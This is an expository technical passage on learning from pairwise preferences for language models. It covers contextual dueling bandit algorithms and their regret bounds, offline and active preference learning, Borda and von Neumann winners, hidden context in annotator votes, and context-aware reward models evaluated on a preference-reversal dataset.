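Testing becomes far harder when people choose from larger sets. Luce's axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, applies to every such set. In 2019 Arjun Seshadri and Johan Ugander proved that any general test of the axiom with a low worst-case error needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of options, because violations can occur in any of the possible sets. A test that looks only for violations among pairs needs far fewer observations, and Makur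 and Singh note that this requirement grows with the number of items and votes in the same way as their own. Such a test would miss an effect that appears only when people choose among three or more responses at once.

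## Learning while choosing responses: contextual bandits

A chatbot that shows each user two answers and asks which is better collects comparisons while serving people. It learns most from pairs it is unsure about, but users then have to read some poor answers. Statisticians study this trade-off as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") while paying for every pull. In a dueling bandit, the learner tries two options at a time and sees only which one wins. In a contextual dueling bandit, the best option also depends on the context.

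### The protocol

Each round t has four steps.

1. A context x_t arrives, with K possible responses.
2. The learner offers two of them, y_t and y′_t.
3. A person picks one, with the probability that the conditional Bradley-Terry model gives.
4. The learner pays regret for having offered anything other than the best response, y*_t.

The total regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t [ u(x_t, y*_t) − ½(u(x_t, y_t) + u(x_t, y′_t)) ].

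For the lay adult with time, medical answers A, B and C have utilities of 0, 2 and 1. Offering B and C gives a regret of 0.5, and offering A and C gives 1.5. A more lenient measure, weak regret, counts only the better of the two responses, which makes sense if the user can ignore the other. Weak regret is 0 for B and C, and 1 for A and C. Context offsets cancel from both measures, but adding up regret over contexts assumes that the contexts share a noise scale.

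The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that contexts do not depend on the learner's past choices, which is false within a conversation. The second is that the utility belongs to a known class, usually u(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) with m known features. If the features omit something that matters, the learner may keep choosing the wrong response in some contexts.

The fitting method is still maximum likelihood, but unlike with a fixed dataset, the learner chooses which pairs people compare, so it can collect comparisons where its estimates are uncertain. Because these choices depend on earlier votes, the comparisons are not independent and ordinary standard errors may be wrong. Bandit algorithms use wider confidence regions that remain valid when the learner uses earlier votes to choose later comparisons.

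### One algorithm, step by step

*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) presents an algorithm called Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP). It first selects random pairs until their feature differences span the feature space. Every round after that works as follows.

1. Estimate the weights ŵ by maximum likelihood from all the votes so far.
2. Add up z zᵀ over the past comparisons, where z is the feature difference between the two responses. The resulting matrix V records how much evidence there is in each direction. The uncertainty of a new difference z is √(zᵀV⁻¹z).
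3. Build a confidence region around ŵ that contains the true weights with high probability. Within it, the utility difference between two responses can deviate from the estimate ŵ · z by at most a margin of η times the uncertainty, where η is a fixed multiplier.
4. Drop every response that trails some other response by more than the margin for that pair.
5. From the responses that remain, offer the pair with the largest uncertainty, and add the vote to the data.

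Suppose a clinician asks the medical question in an emergency, a context the learner has never seen. The model has two binary features. The first is 1 when the answer is technical and the asker is a clinician, and the second is 1 when the answer advises seeking care and the matter is urgent. Here A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (0, 1). The learner has 100 comparisons of A with B from clinicians in non-urgent cases, and 25 of C with B from lay people in emergencies. V is therefore diagonal, with entries 100 and 25. Suppose the estimated weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and η is 3.

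| Pair | Estimated lead | Uncertainty | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | √(1/100) = 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C over B | 0.5 | √(1/25) = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.3 | √(1/100 + 1/25) = 0.22 | 0.67 |

B trails A by more than the margin, so the learner drops it. C might still be better than A, so the learner offers A and C. It would have offered them even if B had remained, because their difference is the most uncertain. If the true weights are 0.7 and 0.6, the round adds 0.05 to the regret, whereas offering B and C would have added 0.4. The vote reduces the margin between A and C only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. Once only one response remains, the learner offers it against itself, which adds no information or regret.

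The multiplier η is 3 here, but the regret proof requires about 90 in the worst case it allows for two features, a thousand rounds and 95% confidence. With margins that wide, the learner would not have dropped B. In practice people tune η, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

### Why the number of contexts does not matter

MaxInP's regret is at most of order m√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of features. Bandit papers usually write this bound as d√T.

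1. With high probability the true weights stay inside the confidence region, so the learner never drops the best response.
2. Any response it offers has an estimated deficit against the best one no larger than their margin. The estimate can be wrong by another margin, so the true deficit is at most twice the margin.
3. The offered pair has the largest margin of all surviving pairs. Each round therefore costs at most 2η times the uncertainty of the offered pair.
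4. These uncertainties shrink as data accumulate. With one feature, the uncertainty after k comparisons is about 1/√k, and adding this up over T rounds gives about 2√T. With m features that each get T/m of the comparisons, the total is about m · 2√(T/m) = 2√(mT).
5. A confidence region that covers m directions at once needs an η that grows as √m. Multiplying √m by √(mT) gives m√T.

Like the error of pooled estimates, the bound does not depend on the number of contexts, because old votes provide evidence about the same m features in every new context. With 20 features and 100,000 rounds, m√T is about 6,300, or 0.06 per round before constants. If each context had its own utility table, every new context would add K − 1 features. With a new context in every round, m would be at least as large as T, making the bound uninformative.

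No algorithm can do much better. Saha and Gopalan prove a lower bound of order √(mT) by turning an ordinary bandit into a dueling one. In the ordinary bandit, the learner tries one response at a time and sees its utility plus Gumbel noise. If it tries two responses in turn and notes which scored higher, it gets a Bradley-Terry vote, by the random utility derivation. A dueling algorithm can therefore solve the ordinary bandit, so the known lower bound for the ordinary bandit, also of order √(mT), applies to the dueling bandit too.

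*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) shows that the same lower bound holds for weak regret, so in the worst case it is no easier to ensure that one of the two responses is good. The lower bound rises to m√T if each feature can be as large as 1, instead of the feature vector having length at most 1.

### Assumptions and bounds compared

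The gap between √(mT) and m√T depends on the number of responses. Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, Sta'D, sorts past comparisons into groups so that the votes within a group are independent. Its margin can then cover only the K responses on offer instead of every direction, so η grows with √(log K) instead of √m. This makes η noticeably smaller for a short menu. When K is exponential in m, as it might well be for free text, √(mT log K) is again of order m√T.

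Later work relaxes the assumptions. The table leaves out logarithms of T and constants that depend on the choice formula.

| Algorithm | Responses on offer | Choice formula | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP (Saha and Gopalan) | Independent draws each round | Logistic | m√T |
| Sta'D (Saha and Gopalan) | Independent draws each round | Logistic | √(mT log K) |
| CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | Features span the whole space in every round | Any known smooth curve | m√T |
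| Sup-CoLSTIM (Bengs and colleagues) | Features span the whole space in every round | Any known smooth curve | √(mT log K) |
| VACDB (Di and colleagues) | Arbitrary | Any known smooth curve | m√(Σσ_t²) + m |

CoLSTIM adds random noise to each response's estimated utility, with more noise where the learner is less certain, and picks the response with the highest total as its first. The second is the response with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first. At least one of the two therefore tends to have a high estimated utility, whereas MaxInP uses only uncertainty to choose among the responses it has not ruled out.

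*Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduces VACDB. VACDB uses a penalty on large weights instead of a random start, so the responses on offer can be chosen in any way. In the regret bound, σ_t² is the variance of the vote in round t, which is p(1 − p) if the first response wins with probability p. If votes were perfectly predictable, the regret would be of order m and hardly grow with T.

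This ideal case cannot occur in the Bradley-Terry model when utilities are bounded. The full bound also divides by κ, the smallest slope of the choice curve over the allowed utility differences. For the logistic curve, the slope at any difference equals the variance of the vote at that difference, so σ_t² is never below κ, and the leading term is at least m√(T/κ). Using the variance can therefore improve the factor 1/κ to 1/√κ at best, which is still useful when κ is small.

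MaxInP performed differently in two sets of simulations. In Bengs and colleagues' tests, with 50 responses and ten features, it did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. In Di and colleagues' tests, with 32 responses and five features, it came close to CoLSTIM, and VACDB did better than both. Di and colleagues tuned the margins of every algorithm, while Bengs and colleagues set MaxInP's margins by a simple formula, which probably explains part of the difference. All these experiments simulated voters from the assumed model, so they provide little evidence of how the algorithms would perform with people whose utilities are not linear in the chosen features.

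### Learning from logged comparisons

Developers of language models often train on comparisons collected earlier, sometimes between responses from other models. They have no later round in which to correct a mistake, so a large margin of uncertainty is a reason to avoid a response, whereas in MaxInP it is a reason to offer it.

Suppose the estimated weight for C in the example is 0.9 instead of 0.5. A greedy rule chooses C because C leads B by 0.9, while A leads B by 0.8. A pessimistic rule subtracts the margins first. A's lead is then at least 0.5 and C's is at least 0.3, so the rule chooses A.

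Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to whole policies. Let h be the average feature vector of a policy's responses over the prompts, minus a fixed reference vector v. Their method picks the policy that maximises

ŵ · h − η √(hᵀV⁻¹h).

The loss compared with the best policy is at most of order √(m/n) times a coverage coefficient, √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h), where h belongs to the best policy and Σ = V/n describes the mix of comparisons in the data. Only the best policy needs good coverage, because the penalty keeps the learner away from bad responses that people never compared. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor over all problems with the same coverage.

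The reference vector removes a context offset. Suppose that two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature's weight. That weight affects both responses equally, but without a reference vector it still makes the penalty enormous. Subtracting (1, 0) from both leaves only the feature on which they differ. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

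Nobody can compute this penalty exactly for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the trained model close to responses that the data cover. It is a rough substitute because it depends on how likely the reference model is to write a response, not on how often people have judged similar responses. If the reference model is equally likely to write two responses, the KL penalty treats them alike, even if people have judged one a hundred times and never judged the other.

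*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that when the objective includes a KL penalty, a learner needs no separate allowance for uncertainty and can use the policy that looks best on its current estimates. The formula for the best policy suggests why. If utilities in a context span a range R, the policy gives every response at least e^(−R/β) times its probability under the reference model, so it keeps sampling all of them. With R = 3 and β = 1, this minimum is 5% of the reference probability. With β = 0.1, it is about one ten-trillionth, which is practically no exploration. Zhu and colleagues' example of greedy failure is consistent with this result because the policy in their example always picks the single response with the highest estimate.

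### Choosing which contexts to label

A developer who pays annotators can often choose the prompts as well as the responses. Regret during annotation doesn't matter, because the annotators are paid to read poor answers too, so the developer only needs the final policy to be good. Zhu and colleagues point out that their error bound suggests searching all the prompts for the pair of responses whose difference in utility is most uncertain, and having people judge that pair next.

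*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that the common practice of drawing prompts at random can leave a loss that does not shrink. With its method of actively choosing prompts, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T labels. The paper also reports that this method outperforms random sampling on real datasets.

Random sampling can miss rare contexts. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 concerns an emergency, and only emergencies provide information about the weight on advice to seek care. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, which would leave the learner with no data on how to answer one. An active learner would request a label for an emergency early on, because no previous comparison covers this feature. Such rare prompts barely affect the average over all prompts, so active selection is most valuable to a developer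 who wants good answers in every context. However, a rule that selects prompts only by uncertainty will also use labels on garbled or bizarre prompts, since these tend to have unusual features too.

### Large gaps in utility

The bounds for the linear algorithms above contain the factor 1/κ, which grows exponentially with the largest utility difference, as does the constant in the error bound for a fixed dataset. However, a learner that chooses its own comparisons can look for pairs of responses with closer utilities.

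*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by minimising preference regret, which measures the loss in win probability instead of utility. Win probabilities are easier to learn because when the utility gap between two responses is large, even a large error in estimating it hardly changes the win probability. The learner also adds a bonus for exploration.

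If the opponent is weak, however, preference regret can be small even when the learner loses substantial utility. Two responses whose utilities exceed the opponent's by 8 and by 10 both beat it almost every time, so choosing the worse one adds almost no preference regret, even though the better one would win 88.1% of direct contests between the two. When a response trails its opponent by at most 1, its shortfall in win probability is at least 23% of its shortfall in utility, so small preference regret guarantees small utility regret. The opponents therefore have to improve along with the learner. The online setting in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* makes this possible because people judge responses that the current language model has just written.

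### Learning without a utility

Suppose that, in the same context, answer A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. No utilities can reproduce this cycle, and no answer beats both of the others, so the learner needs another definition of the best choice.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposes the von Neumann winner, a lottery over responses that wins at least half the time against any single response. In the example, the lottery picks A with probability 1/7, B with 2/7 and C with 4/7. Its win rate against A is 1/7 × 50% + 2/7 × 10% + 4/7 × 70% = 50%, and its win rate is also 50% against B and C.

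Such a lottery always exists. Suppose two players each choose a response, and the player whose response wins the duel gains a point from the other. The rules are the same for both, so neither has an advantage if both play as well as possible. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that each player has a lottery that does not lose on average, whatever the other plays.

Dudík and colleagues include context by holding the duels between policies, which are rules that assign a response to every context. With three contexts and three responses there are 27 policies, and the winner is a lottery over them. Averaged over contexts, it wins at least half of its duels against each policy, but it may win less than half in a particular context if the class of policies is restricted.

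A is the Borda winner in the example because it wins 60% of its duels on average, while C wins 55% and B wins 35%. The von Neumann lottery, however, picks A least often. Dudík and colleagues object that adding copies of a response can change the Borda winner. If the list contains A twice, C's score rises to 60% and A's falls to 56.7%. Copies don't change the von Neumann winner in this way. This matters for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

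Their simplest algorithm runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy chooses one of the two responses, and the winner of the vote gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1. With N policies, the regret is of order √(KT log N), even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences, so a √T rate is possible without any utility. However, the algorithm's running time and memory are proportional to N, which is very large for most useful policy classes. Two faster algorithms use a standard classification method to search the policies, but their regret grows as T^(2/3). All three bounds also grow with a power of K, so they are of little use when a response can be any text.

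### Borda regret and what a utility buys

In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) keep a fixed list of items and give features to each pair instead of each item, so the preferences may contain cycles. The learner's regret in a round is how far the Borda scores of the two offered items fall short of the best score. They prove that regret of order m^(2/3)T^(2/3) is unavoidable in the worst case.

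The proof uses a list of items, half of them good and half bad. Any two good items are evenly matched, and a good item beats a bad one about three times in four. One good item does slightly better than the others against the bad items, so it has the highest Borda score. Comparing good items with each other never reveals which one it is, so the learner has to offer bad items, and it loses at least 0.25 each time.

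A short calculation gives the exponent 2/3. Suppose the learner explores for N rounds, with constant regret per round, and then commits to the item that looks best. Its estimate has an error of about 1/√N, so the remaining rounds add regret of about T/√N. The total, N + T/√N, is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), which makes the total about T^(2/3) as well. Wu and colleagues' algorithm has this form and nearly matches the lower bound. In a simulation based on crowdworkers' comparisons of 100 historical events, it had the lowest regret after a million rounds.

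When preferences follow a Bradley-Terry utility, an algorithm does not need to include bad responses in its comparisons. Comparing two good responses reveals which has the higher utility, and that response also does better against every other response. Wu and colleagues show that the Borda regret is then at most a constant multiple of the utility regret. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so a utility shortfall of 1 lowers the Borda score by at most 0.25. An algorithm with utility regret of order m√T therefore has Borda regret of the same order.

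Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. To halve its average regret per round, the learner needs four times as many rounds at the √T rate, which applies with a utility, and eight times as many at the T^(2/3) rate. With a utility, the learner also looks for a single best response in each context instead of a lottery over responses, and the bounds depend on the number of responses only through its logarithm or not at all.

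The saving depends on the preferences actually coming from a utility. On Wu and colleagues' list of good and bad items, a learner that assumed the Bradley-Terry model would soon drop the bad items. The good items would then tie, so the learner would rate them as equally good and never make the comparisons that could prove this wrong.

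## Context left out and context stated

Preference datasets rarely record everything that influenced the voters. Fitting one utility to such data combines votes from different situations, and the fitted utility may not match voters' preferences in any of them. Developers can instead include the context in the reward model's input, but this helps only if the model's output depends on it.

### How hidden context shrinks utility gaps

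Suppose response A leads B by μ on average, and an unrecorded circumstance raises the gap by d in half of the cases and lowers it by d in the other half. A's overall win rate is the average of σ(μ + d) and σ(μ − d), which gives odds of

(e^μ + cosh d) / (e^(−μ) + cosh d), where cosh d = (e^d + e^(−d)) / 2.

If d = 0, then cosh d = 1 and the odds are e^μ, as in the Bradley-Terry model. As d grows, cosh d becomes much larger than the other terms and the odds approach 1. With an average gap of 1, A wins 73.1% of comparisons when d = 0, 61.1% when d = 2 and 52.0% when d = 4. An analyst who did not know the circumstance would infer gaps of 1, 0.45 and 0.08.

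The circumstance in this example is a fair coin toss, unrelated to anything in the data. Leaving out such a variable biases the other estimates here, although it would not in an ordinary linear regression. The bias arises because σ flattens towards its ends. A's win rate rises by 22 percentage points when the gap goes from 1 to 3, but falls by 46 when the gap goes from 1 to −1.

Gaps shrink most where the hidden contexts disagree most, so the ranking can change. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the effect would be the same as a larger noise scale, and the ranking would stay the same. A response that leads its rival by 0.6 in every context wins 64.6% of the time, so its lead looks larger in the fitted model than A's average lead of 1 with d = 2.

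### Mixtures that no utility fits

The earlier example of hard and easy prompts showed that an average of Bradley-Terry probabilities need not follow a Bradley-Terry model. The average in that example still satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, but some other mixtures do not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with three responses, here called J, K and L, and a hidden context with three values.

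| Share of cases | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In each case the annotator always picks the response with the higher utility, which is the limit of the Bradley-Terry model as the noise goes to zero. J therefore beats K 60% of the time, K beats L 90%, and J beats L 60%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require J to beat L at least 90% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model would require 93.1%. A mixture can even contain a cycle.

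The fitting procedure still returns a utility for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these utilities rank the responses by Borda score, which is the average win rate. The proof is short when each pair appears equally often.

1. Let p(a, c) be the overall rate at which a beats c, and u the fitted utility. At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to u(a) is zero, which means that Σ σ(u(a) − u(c)) = Σ p(a, c), with both sums over all c other than a. The fitted model therefore predicts the right average win rate for every response.
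2. Add ½ to both sides, as if a had also faced itself. Since σ(0) = ½, the left side becomes F(u(a)), where F(t) = Σ σ(t − u(c)) and the sum now covers every response. F is the same function for all of them.
3. F is strictly increasing, so a response has a higher fitted utility exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

In the example, J wins 60% of its comparisons on average, K 65% and L 25%. The fitted utilities are about 1.03, 1.17 and 0. The model therefore predicts that K beats J 53.6% of the time, although J wins 60% of their direct comparisons. K ranks first because it does so well against L.

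Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the context determines each choice completely, but the proof uses only the overall win rates. It therefore also covers contexts in which people choose with Bradley-Terry noise. The other conditions are more restrictive:

- Each pair must appear equally often. If nine comparisons in ten were between J and K, the fit would put J first. The proof also works when both responses are independent draws from one distribution, such as a language model's answers to a given prompt. The Borda score is then the win rate against that model's typical answer.
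- The data must be unlimited. A response that has won every comparison also needs a small penalty on large utilities to keep its estimate finite. The penalty does not affect the argument, because it adds another increasing term to F.
- Each response must have its own free utility. A neural reward model shares its weights between responses, so it can reproduce their individual win rates only approximately.

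### Borda score or expected utility

In the medical example, the clinician and the lay adult with time both prefer B, the long plain answer, to C, the advice to seek care at once, by a utility difference of 1. Suppose that they make up 70% of the people who ask. The other 30% face a graver emergency than the one in the table, and for them B trails C by 4. B's overall win rate is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7%.

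B's expected utility minus C's is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. A reward model that is not given the context scores B 0.07 higher than C, even though people would be better off with C on average.

Votes measure strong preferences poorly. If B trailed C by 40 in an emergency instead of 4, B would still win 51.2% of the comparisons, down from 51.7%, because people in an emergency already vote for C almost every time. A better fitting method can't solve this problem, because the win rate would also be 51.7% if everyone preferred B by 0.07, in which case B would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by expected utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited votes on every pair.

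Under mild conditions, the two rankings agree if the hidden context adds an independent random amount to each response's utility, with the same distribution for every response. This is plausible for small differences in taste, but not in the medical example, where an emergency lowers the utility of a long answer and raises that of a warning.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the case for expected utility with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on the students' preferences learns to leave the grants out. This slightly improves the answers for most students but seriously harms those who need the money.

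Expected utility is also the standard criterion for one person who is uncertain about their situation. Someone who doesn't know whether a symptom is dangerous would want the advice that is best on average over the possibilities, counting the full harm of the severe ones. This supports C, even though most votes favour B.

The case for the Borda score starts from the fact that comparisons don't supply the common scale across contexts that expected utility requires. When the context determines each choice, the Borda score replaces a response's utility with its percentile among the available responses in that context, then averages the percentiles across contexts. Stronger preferences therefore don't give anyone's vote more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a strength, since it may be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

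*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects to averaging rewards across prompts because their scales can differ. In its example, one response's reward is higher by a million on 0.1% of prompts and lower by 1 on all the others, so it has the higher average but wins on very few prompts. If the large lead reflected a real benefit, such as saving lives, the average would be the better guide.

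The Borda score also has weaknesses. Besides the problem with copies that Dudík and colleagues raised, the order of two responses can depend on which others are available. In the example with J, K and L, removing L would move J from second place to first, even though nobody's opinion of J or K would have changed.

Annotators can also gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose three annotators rank K above J above L, and two rank J above K above L. K wins 80% of its comparisons and J wins 70%. If the two who prefer J pretend to like L better than K, K's win rate drops to 60% and J comes first. Averaging numerical ratings does not remove this incentive, because annotators can exaggerate ratings too.

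Expected utility seems the better aim when the hidden context is a circumstance any user might be in, such as an emergency. When the hidden context is a lasting difference between people, the choice of aim depends on whether strong preferences should count for more, which statistics cannot settle. In either case, a developer who has only votes without context gets something close to a Borda ranking, even if they intended something else.

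### Estimating a spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. Their reward model returns a distribution of possible utilities for each response instead of a single number. In the simpler version, the distribution is normal, and training fits its mean and standard deviation to the votes with the formula that Fang and colleagues later used in their variance-aware model. A response whose utility differs greatly across hidden contexts should get a large standard deviation.

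They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. In the original data, a network could often predict the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied.

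They then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness votes scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness votes and 25.1% for one trained on both. The distributional models also detected the mixture. In the version that models utility as a normal distribution, the text explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness votes and 77% for harmlessness votes, but only 53% for the combined data.

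A cautious developer can score each response by the low end of its utility range instead of the mean. In a model that assigns probabilities to ten utility levels, scoring by the bottom 1% of the range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of votes.

A large spread shows that votes on a response are unpredictable, but not why. Annotators may have followed different standards or simply found the choice difficult. The method also treats the utilities of the two responses as independent, although one emergency changes both. Even a correct spread would not help a chatbot determine whether the current user needs answer B or answer C. In later work, Fang and colleagues add absolute quality labels, and other researchers try to recover the contexts or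 include them in the input.

### When hidden contexts can be recovered

Suppose each annotator belongs to one of two types, and nobody recorded which. If every annotator votes once on the same pair, the votes give only an estimate of the overall win rate. That rate depends on three unknowns: each type's probability of choosing the first response, and the share of annotators in the first type. More annotators would make the estimate more precise, but the three unknowns still couldn't be determined from it.

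Several votes from each annotator give more information, because the analyst can count how often each pattern of votes occurs.

| Pairs on which each annotator votes | Possible patterns | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

With three pairs, there are seven unknowns, which are each of the two types' probabilities on each pair and the share of annotators who belong to one type. The frequencies determine all seven, except for which type is labeled first, if the types differ on every pair and votes are independent within a type. Two votes by the same person on one pair can show that annotators differ, as in the earlier comparison of wavering with firm disagreement, but not what the types are.

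A long fixed list of items can partly make up for single votes. Five items form ten pairs, while a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models has nine parameters: four utilities for each type and one share. In 2022 Xiaomin Zhang and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional cases, the win rates determine such a mixture if the list is long enough. But this assumes that the logistic curve is exactly right and that there are exactly two types. It doesn't help with ordinary reward data, where every prompt is new and people compare its two responses only once.

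A developer can infer an unstated context from repeated judgments only if the context lasts from one judgment to the next. An annotator's profession lasts, so votes on different prompts can reveal it, as long as the utility of each type of annotator follows a common pattern across prompts. An emergency may be over by the next question, so to detect it a developer would need several judgments about the same situation, for example by asking the person to rank four answers at once.

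### Putting the context into the input

Recording the context avoids the need to recover it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, start from the idea that a prompt only partly expresses what the user wants. In their model, utility depends on the user's intent i:

P(y1 beats y2 given i) = σ(u(i, y1) − u(i, y2)).

Users with many different intents could write the same prompt, so an annotator who sees only the prompt has to guess what the user intended. Pitis and colleagues suggest that this is one reason two annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons in some datasets.

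Stating a context z, such as "the user is a clinician", narrows the range of intents. Let p_z be the probability of context z given the prompt, and Δ_z the utility difference between the two responses in that context. Pitis and colleagues take expected utility as the target, so the utility difference for the prompt alone is Δ = Σ p_z Δ_z. A two-step model estimates the probabilities as p̂_z and the differences as Δ̂_z, and predicts Δ̂ = Σ p̂_z Δ̂_z.

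To bound the error, they add and subtract Σ p_z Δ̂_z:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p_z (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ (p_z − p̂_z) Δ̂_z.

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p_z |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |p_z − p̂_z| |Δ̂_z|.

The first sum is the error in predicting preferences within each context. The second is the error in inferring the context, and mistakes about a context count more when the predicted gap in that context is large.

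Suppose two contexts have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model estimates 0.6 and 0.4. The utility differences are 2 and −3, and the model estimates both exactly. The true overall difference is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and the estimate is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the error is 1.0. In the bound, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, so the bound equals the error.

The bound can also be far too loose. If the differences were 2 and 3, the true value would be 2.2 and the estimate 2.4, an error of 0.2, but the bound would still be 1.0. Confusing contexts does little harm when the same response is better in every context. Subtracting a suitable constant k from every Δ̂_z tightens the bound to reflect this. The subtraction leaves the second sum in the exact expression unchanged because the errors in the probabilities sum to zero. With k = 2.5, the bound falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2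 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the actual error.

The amount of detail in the context determines whether inferring the context or predicting the preference is harder. With no added context, there is nothing to infer, and all the error comes from predicting preferences from the prompt. At the other extreme, the context could state the preferred response in full. Predicting the preference would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful contexts lie in between, such as a user profile that settles many comparisons.

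The bound applies to a model that averages over contexts. The Borda theorem shows that an ordinary reward model trained on votes without context does not do this. Given the two utility differences in the 70–30 example and their probabilities, a developer could calculate either the expected difference of −0.5 or the win rate of 51.7%. Stating the context therefore lets the developer choose how to combine preferences, provided that the utility differences share a common scale.

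### Comparisons that reverse with the context

This approach requires a reward model that responds to the stated context. Most preference datasets can't test this, because the same response is better in almost any context. Pitis and colleagues therefore built the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset, with over 20,000 paired examples. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and the response preferred in one context is the worse one in the other. A model that ignores the context gets half of the examples right, however well it judges quality.

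In one prompt, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student needs it for a nutrition class in the first context and for a business competition in the second. One response discusses vitamins and the history of the dish, while the other discusses sales and supply chains. The dataset states each context both as a short criterion for a good response and as a scenario that explains why the user is asking.

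GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples. When people checked 100 of them, they agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

The table shows the accuracy of seven models when given the context. Without it, the accuracy of all seven was close to 50% on the first three tests. The third test, Multifaceted Bench, comes from other researchers and uses system prompts as contexts. For the last column, Pitis and colleagues took votes from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to give higher scores to poor responses. A model that follows this instruction should disagree with the votes, so lower accuracy is better.

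| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Agreement with votes when told to prefer poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13 billion parameters) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% | 71.9% |
| Prometheus-2 (7 billion) | 79.9% | 67.5% | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) | 85.0% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 64.8% |
| Mistral, trained on reversals (7 billion) | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% | 51.8% |
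| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% | 39.3% |

The existing models used the context, but they were better at applying an explicit criterion than at working out what a scenario implied. Training on about 34,000 examples, including the reversals, improved performance substantially. The 98.5% accuracy overstates the model's ability, since the training and test examples come from the same generator. The 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the model learned something general.

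The last column shows how limited that ability was. The reversal-trained model normally agrees with 77% of Chatbot Arena votes. When instructed to prefer poor responses, it still agreed with 52%, whereas following the instruction fully would have lowered agreement to about 23%. The unusual instruction may be hard for a network trained to reward quality, but the two large general-purpose models followed it better. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

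### Guessing the context from the prompt or from past votes

The Chatbot Arena votes had no recorded context, so Pitis and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest one from the prompt and the two responses. This raised the reversal-trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response had won, its suggested contexts raised accuracy to 90.9%. That figure is partly circular, because a context written with knowledge of the winner can reveal it. But the small gain without that knowledge suggests that inferring the context is the harder part when a prompt reveals little about the user.

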